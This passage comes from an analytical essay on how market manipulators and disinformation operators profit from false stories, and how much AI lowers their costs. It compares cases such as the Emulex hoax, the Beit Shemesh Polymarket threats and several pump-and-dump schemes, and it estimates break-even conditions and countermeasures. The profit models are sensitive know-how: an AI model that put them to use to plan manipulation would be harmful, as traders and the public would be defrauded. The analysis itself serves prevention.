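If a bet settles on what at least two of three independent sources report, an attacker with a 10% chance of corrupting each source has a 2.8% chance of changing the result, and he has to pay for three attempts instead of one. This protection disappears if the sources copy each other, since a single forged statement could then change them all. News outlets often rely on the same military briefing, and a minor event may have only one reporter. After the incident, Polymarket moved its Paris temperature bets to a different weather station, which left them dependent on one thermometer.

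Position limits would cap the payoff only if they applied to the number of contracts rather than the money spent. At a quarter of a cent each, 900,000 "no" contracts on the Beit Shemesh missile cost $2,250, so a $25,000 spending limit would not have stopped anyone from buying them. A limit of 25,000 contracts would have cut the possible payout from $900,000 to $25,000. On an exchange without identity checks, a trader could get around that limit by using 36 accounts. Limits also restrict informed traders who might otherwise correct a false price.

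Identity checks make those limits enforceable and raise the chance of detection. They also expose people who have good reasons to hide their bets, such as critics of a repressive government, and may push dishonest traders to exchanges without them. Knowing a trader's name is not enough to recover all the proceeds if authorities can't reach the trader. Brokers knew the names on the China Liberal accounts, but the government recovered only about 70% of the proceeds.

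Banning some contracts eliminates their payoff, but also any useful forecast they provide. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has defended contracts on conflicts as a source of information. The stronger practical objection is that a US ban could send the same bets to Polymarket's overseas exchange, where most of its trading already takes place and the authorities know less about the traders.

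Withholding creator payouts works only against people who depend on advertising income. An AI-written article that earns $2 and costs 11 cents stays profitable until the platform withholds payment for about 95% of such articles. For an article copied by hand at a cost of 50 cents, the threshold is 75%. Platforms could make the penalty much larger by withholding a page's whole monthly income after finding several invented stories. They would need a reliable appeals process, because an honest publisher could lose a month's pay over an error. They would also be giving up content that earns them advertising money.

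AI developers can see some operations before the operator publishes anything. But in the earlier example of 200 posts, losing access to AI would cost the operator only $86, and he could switch to a downloaded model. The requests may also look harmless, as Woolcott's requests for document templates probably did. Neither the developer nor the broker sees both the drafts and the trades. Developers could help more by keeping records that investigators can later match with a suspect's account, but that means storing the private conversations of many innocent users for longer.

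## The cases compared

Most of the money in these cases went to people who are not known to have used AI. Among the operators who used it, the largest known trading profit is the $12,000 that Sun Zheyuan made while posting his soda ash articles.

The gains below are net of what the operators paid for their positions, where that is known. Detection time ends when somebody acts against the people behind the scheme.

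| Case | Payoff channel | Money at stake | Gain | Documented AI use | Main obstacle | Time to detection | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex hoax, 2000 | Short position, then the rebound | $240,000 short | $241,000 | None | Internet Wire's checks | 6 days | 44 months in prison, about $456,000 and restitution |
| Left's Nvidia tweet, 2018 | Shares and options | Unknown | At least $960,000 | None reported | Building a following | 68 months | Conviction |
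| China Liberal, 2025 | Sale of promoted shares | Up to $32 million | $276–308 million | None reported | Buyers for 53 million shares | 1 day (broker) | $214 million forfeiture, criminal charges |
| CTRL, 2025 | Sale of promoted shares | $4.5 million | $6.05 million | None reported | Thin trading | 8 months (broker's freeze), 12 months (seizure) | $10.3 million seizure |
| Dreamland, 2026 | Sale of promoted shares | Unknown | Up to $17.7 million | None reported | Broker's cancellations | 1 month | $9.3 million seizure |
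| Soda ash, 2023 | Futures | Unknown | $12,000 | 17 articles | Tiny audience | 26 months (notice of case), 32 months (penalty) | Loss of gain, $57,000 fine |
| Touchstone, 2024 | Shares | Almost £70,000 | None (£70,000 possible) | Document templates | Company's doubts | About 4 months after last purchase | Suspended prison sentence |
| Pentagon photograph, 2023 | No known trader | Unknown | $1,450 possible per $1 million | The image | Correction within about 20 minutes | Author unknown | None known |
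| False Bitcoin approval, 2024 | Probably bitcoin | Unknown | Unknown; hacker received about $50,000 | None reported | Access to the SEC's account | 9 months (hacker only) | 14 months in prison, $50,000 |
| Netanyahu rumour, 2026 | No known trader behind it | Unknown | $2,800 possible per $10,000 | Apparently one video | Few buyers, or little price change | Authors unknown | None known |
| Median polls, 2026 | No bets found | None known | $740 possible per $10,000 | None reported | Thin trading | About 5 days | None known |
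| Beit Shemesh, 2026 | Bet on a missile strike | Unknown | None known ($900,000 claimed) | None reported | Reporter's refusal | 6 days | Account bans |
| Myrnohrad map, 2025 | Bet on a town's capture | Unknown; $1.3 million across all users | Unknown | None reported | Access to the map | Unknown | Unknown |
| Five-minute Bitcoin bets, 2026 | Bets on Bitcoin's price | Unknown | $8.2 million across 821 accounts | None reported | Price had to be near the threshold | Unknown | Unknown |
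| Britain Today page, 2026 | Creator payouts | None | $1,500 a month | Images and video | Removal by Meta | Unknown | Loss of the page |

The CTRL gain comes from adding up the ten accounts' profits on their June 2025 sales in the U.S. Department of Justice complaint.

In the Dreamland case, someone tried to create demand by placing orders through other people's accounts, without having to persuade them. Social media accounts had promoted the company as a "short squeeze", a price rise that forces short sellers to buy shares back at a loss. On 13 May 2026 the shares, which had not closed above $2.36 all year, reached $30. Around the same time, someone used a financial adviser's login to order about $22.9 million of shares through three clients' accounts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The broker appears to have cancelled every purchase. At about the same time, a fund that had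 bought shares directly from Dreamland sold $17.7 million of them. The orders could have absorbed about 92% of the shares the fund sold. When prosecutors announced the case, they did not say who had used the login.

The low profits in the AI cases are only weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because someone generating rumours at home usually lacks the advantages that people in the other cases had. The insiders in the pump-and-dump schemes had access to millions of cheap shares, and Andrew Left had spent years building a reputation.

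### Four schemes in numbers

Expected profit is the chance of success (q) times the gain on the position, less the expected penalty and the costs of content, distribution and trading. Many of the values below are guesses, so each scheme has a low, middle and high estimate.

| | Content farm, one month | Rumour with a futures position | Prediction-market price swing | Bet that one source settles |
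|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,000 articles | $100,000 of futures | $10,000 of contracts | 900,000 contracts |
| Gain if it works | $400, $2,000 or $8,000 | $1,000, $5,000 or $10,000 | $740, $1,500 or $2,800 | $900,000 payout |
| Chance of success | Included in the gain | 1%, 5% or 20% | 1%, 5% or 20% | 0.1%, 1% or 5% |
| Content by hand | $3,000 | $51 | $88 | $15 |
| Content with AI | $110 | $5 | $2 | Under $1 |
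| Distribution | $300 | None | $50 | None |
| Trading | None | $20 | $200 | $2,250 stake |
| Expected penalty | $100 | $570 | None | $2,500 |
| **Profit by hand** | −$3,000, −$1,400 or $4,600 | −$631, −$391 or $1,359 | −$331, −$263 or $222 | −$3,865, $4,235 or $40,235 |
| **Profit with AI** | −$110, $1,490 or $7,490 | −$585, −$345 or $1,405 | −$245, −$177 or $308 | −$3,850, $4,250 or $40,250 |

The content farm is estimated to get 100, 500 or 2,000 visits per article, at $4 per thousand visits. Its income depends mostly on audience size, but the cost of writing is large enough to decide whether it makes a profit. AI saves $2,890 a month, which turns a loss into a profit at the middle estimate. If the farm would otherwise copy articles at 50 cents each, it makes $1,100 without AI and only $390 more with it.

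For the futures rumour, the penalty is a 1% chance of Sun's fine. In the middle estimate it costs $570, more than twice the expected return of $250. AI saves $46, which is too little to make the operation profitable. With no penalty, the operator would make $225 with AI and $179 without it.

The prediction-market gains range from half the rise in Karen Bass's Polymarket odds to half the rise in the Netanyahu contracts. The trader uses an overseas exchange and does not expect to be punished. The largest term in the middle estimate is the $200 trading cost, which assumes that buying and selling in a thin market costs 2% of the position. The expected return in that estimate is only $75. AI saves $86 and lowers the break-even chance of success from about 23% to 17%, but the scheme still loses money if the chance of success is 5%.

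For the bet that one source settles, I've assumed nothing about the wider audience. I used the $900,000 position mentioned in the threats against Emanuel Fabian, the price near the end of the dispute, and a 5% chance of a $50,000 penalty. The chance of changing the source matters most, because each percentage point is worth $9,000. The operator breaks even if that chance is about 0.5%, or 3% if the chance of being caught is 50%. Saving $15 on messages makes no difference, but AI would add $9,000 if it made the messages convincing enough to raise the chance of changing the source from 1% to 2%. The estimate also assumes that enough traders would sell 900,000 contracts at that price, which may be unrealistic.

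An operator who spends $60 of labour setting up AI tools needs about 140 posts to recover it, since automation saves about 43 cents a post by Musser's average figures. A content farm could recover the cost almost immediately. On Sun's 17 articles, automation would have saved $46, less than the setup cost, although ready-made chatbots now need very little preparation.

### When a payoff raises the threat

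Cheap content matters much more to an operator who does not expect to be punished. In the middle estimate for the futures rumour, every $100,000 of futures earns $230 after trading costs. With the $570 expected penalty, an operator needs about $270,000 of futures to break even when writing by hand and $250,000 when using AI. Without the penalty, the figures fall to about $22,000 and $2,200. AI cuts the break-even position by 90% without the penalty, but by only about 7% with it. A $2,200 position earns almost nothing per attempt, so the operator would have to repeat the scheme many times.

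The cases suggest four conditions that make a payoff more dangerous. The falsehood has to change the price, or the source that settles a bet, before anyone corrects it, and the operator must be able to sell or collect in that time. The threat grows if the holder is hard to identify, because the expected penalty falls, and if one source decides the outcome, because the operator no longer has to persuade a crowd.

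| Case | Change before correction | Sale or payment in time | Holder hard to identify | One source decides | Clearly met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myrnohrad map | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Five-minute Bitcoin bets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| False Bitcoin approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Emulex hoax | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Left's Nvidia tweet | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| China Liberal, CTRL and Dreamland | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | 2 each |
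| Pentagon photograph, if someone had shorted futures | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Median polls, if someone had bet on Polymarket | Yes, slightly | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Soda ash articles | Unlikely | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Netanyahu rumour | Doubtful | Partly | Yes | No | 1 |
| Beit Shemesh threats | No | No | Yes | Partly | 1 |
| Touchstone bid | No | Untested | No | No | 0 |

These conditions do not apply to the Britain Today page, because its operator had no position to sell.

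Meeting more conditions does not necessarily mean making a larger profit. The China Liberal insiders clearly met only two and made the most money, because they had tens of millions of shares to sell. A trader who met the same two conditions would have made very little from the Pentagon photograph, because the index barely moved. Small companies' share prices move more easily, and Canada's securities regulators (CSA, 2026) warn that scammers often choose small foreign companies with few shares available to trade.

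A trading scheme makes no money, however cheap its content, unless the price changes quickly and the operator can sell in time. When both conditions hold, anonymity and a single settlement source make smaller schemes worthwhile. The five-minute Bitcoin bets offer a test of the single source's effect, since most of the unusual trading disappeared after Polymarket changed the settlement rule, even though the accounts remained anonymous.

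Neither case that met all four conditions is known to have involved AI or required anyone to believe a false article. AI would matter more if the settlement source were a person who could be deceived, as the bettors hoped Fabian would be.

### Who joins in

The best evidence that payoffs attract new operators comes from advertising and creator payouts. The Pakistani operator could publish political videos for a British audience while speaking little English, and the Sri Lankan operator taught others to do similar work. But young people in Veles entered the same business in 2016 by copying articles, so AI may have increased output more than the number of operators. For trading, the evidence is limited to Sun and Christopher Woolcott, and nobody has shown that either man would have stayed out of the business without a chatbot.

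Political operators can also use payoffs to fund their campaigns. The Global Disinformation Index describes advertising income helping to cover running costs, but no case in the table involves a political operator known to have traded on its own false claims. One content farm's advertising income would cover little of an expensive campaign. At the middle estimate of $1,490 a month per farm, it would take about 34 farms to pay for the $600,000-a-year campaign that the Rybar operator proposed in Africa.

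Bystanders can profit from a falsehood they did not create. They pay nothing for content or distribution and, if they act on public information, usually risk no penalty. Prediction markets provide good records of their trades but little evidence of their motives. Dayen points to a $6,000 Polymarket bet on Bass around the time of the false Los Angeles poll. If the buyer paid 61 cents a contract and sold at the 70-cent peak, they would have made about $885. The buyer may have believed the poll, noticed that the contract was cheaper than on Kalshi, or expected Bass to win.

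Bystanders can make an operator's scheme more profitable by buying what the operator wants to sell. Those who already hold a position also have a reason to repeat a rumour. Others may trade against the false price, which leaves the operator less time to profit.

### Failed schemes and missing cases

Touchstone fits the estimate, since Woolcott met none of the four conditions and made no money, but this is a weak test because the conditions were drawn partly from his case. The case also shows a limit of the single-source condition. Woolcott needed only one company to announce his bid, but its managers had time and good reason to check it. Relying on one source is dangerous mainly when that source cannot check a claim, or when someone inside it can change the result.

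The fake polls suggest another requirement, that the price must have room to move. Before the Wisconsin primary, Kalshi gave Francesca Hong a 95% chance of winning, and Polymarket boasted on X of a 96% chance, according to Fortune (2026). Median's poll also had her well ahead. A trader who put $10,000 into her contracts at 95 cents could have gained at most $526, and would have lost the whole stake when David Crowley won. The people who made large returns had bet against both the poll and the market.

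In most of the known cases, someone was caught or a falsehood was exposed, which can badly distort the comparison. Suppose there are 50 careless schemes that each earn $10,000 and 50 careful ones that each earn $100,000. If investigators catch half of the careless schemes and 2% of the careful ones, they will find 25 careless schemes and one careful one. The average profit in the known cases will be about $13,500, although the true average is $55,000.

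The bias can also run the other way. A large price move attracts attention, so investigators may be more likely to find a successful rumour than one that nobody read. Failed attempts then go unrecorded, which makes the chance of success look higher than it is. The number of profitable cases in the table therefore cannot be used to estimate q.

Counting official cases has a similar problem, because one person can be responsible for many schemes. GMT8 Press (2026) describes a Chinese online personality named Jin who manipulated 32 stocks by "grabbing hats", which means buying shares before recommending them to followers. Jin was fined more than 83 million yuan. In the United States, one of the ten CTRL accounts had also traded another Chinese company whose shares rose and fell in a similar way in April 2025. Caixin's *China Targets AI-Generated Misinformation, Illegal Stock Tips in New Cleanup*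 (2025) reports that Chinese regulators closed or punished a batch of accounts in December 2025 for spreading false market information and illegally promoting stocks. Closing an account may stop a scheme without producing a published case.

AI use is probably underreported as well. Woolcott admitted using ChatGPT, and Ban Keke offered AI as a defence. Prosecutors in the US pump-and-dump cases could rely on brokerage records and had little need to find out how promoters wrote their messages. Cases marked "none reported" may therefore still have involved heavy use of AI.

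The Bitcoin study avoids some of this bias because it covers trading in every five-minute period, not just cases where someone was caught. No similar method exists for detecting private approaches to the people whose reports settle bets. Fabian worries that other journalists might accept a share of the winnings. If one did, the only public sign might be a small correction to a news story.
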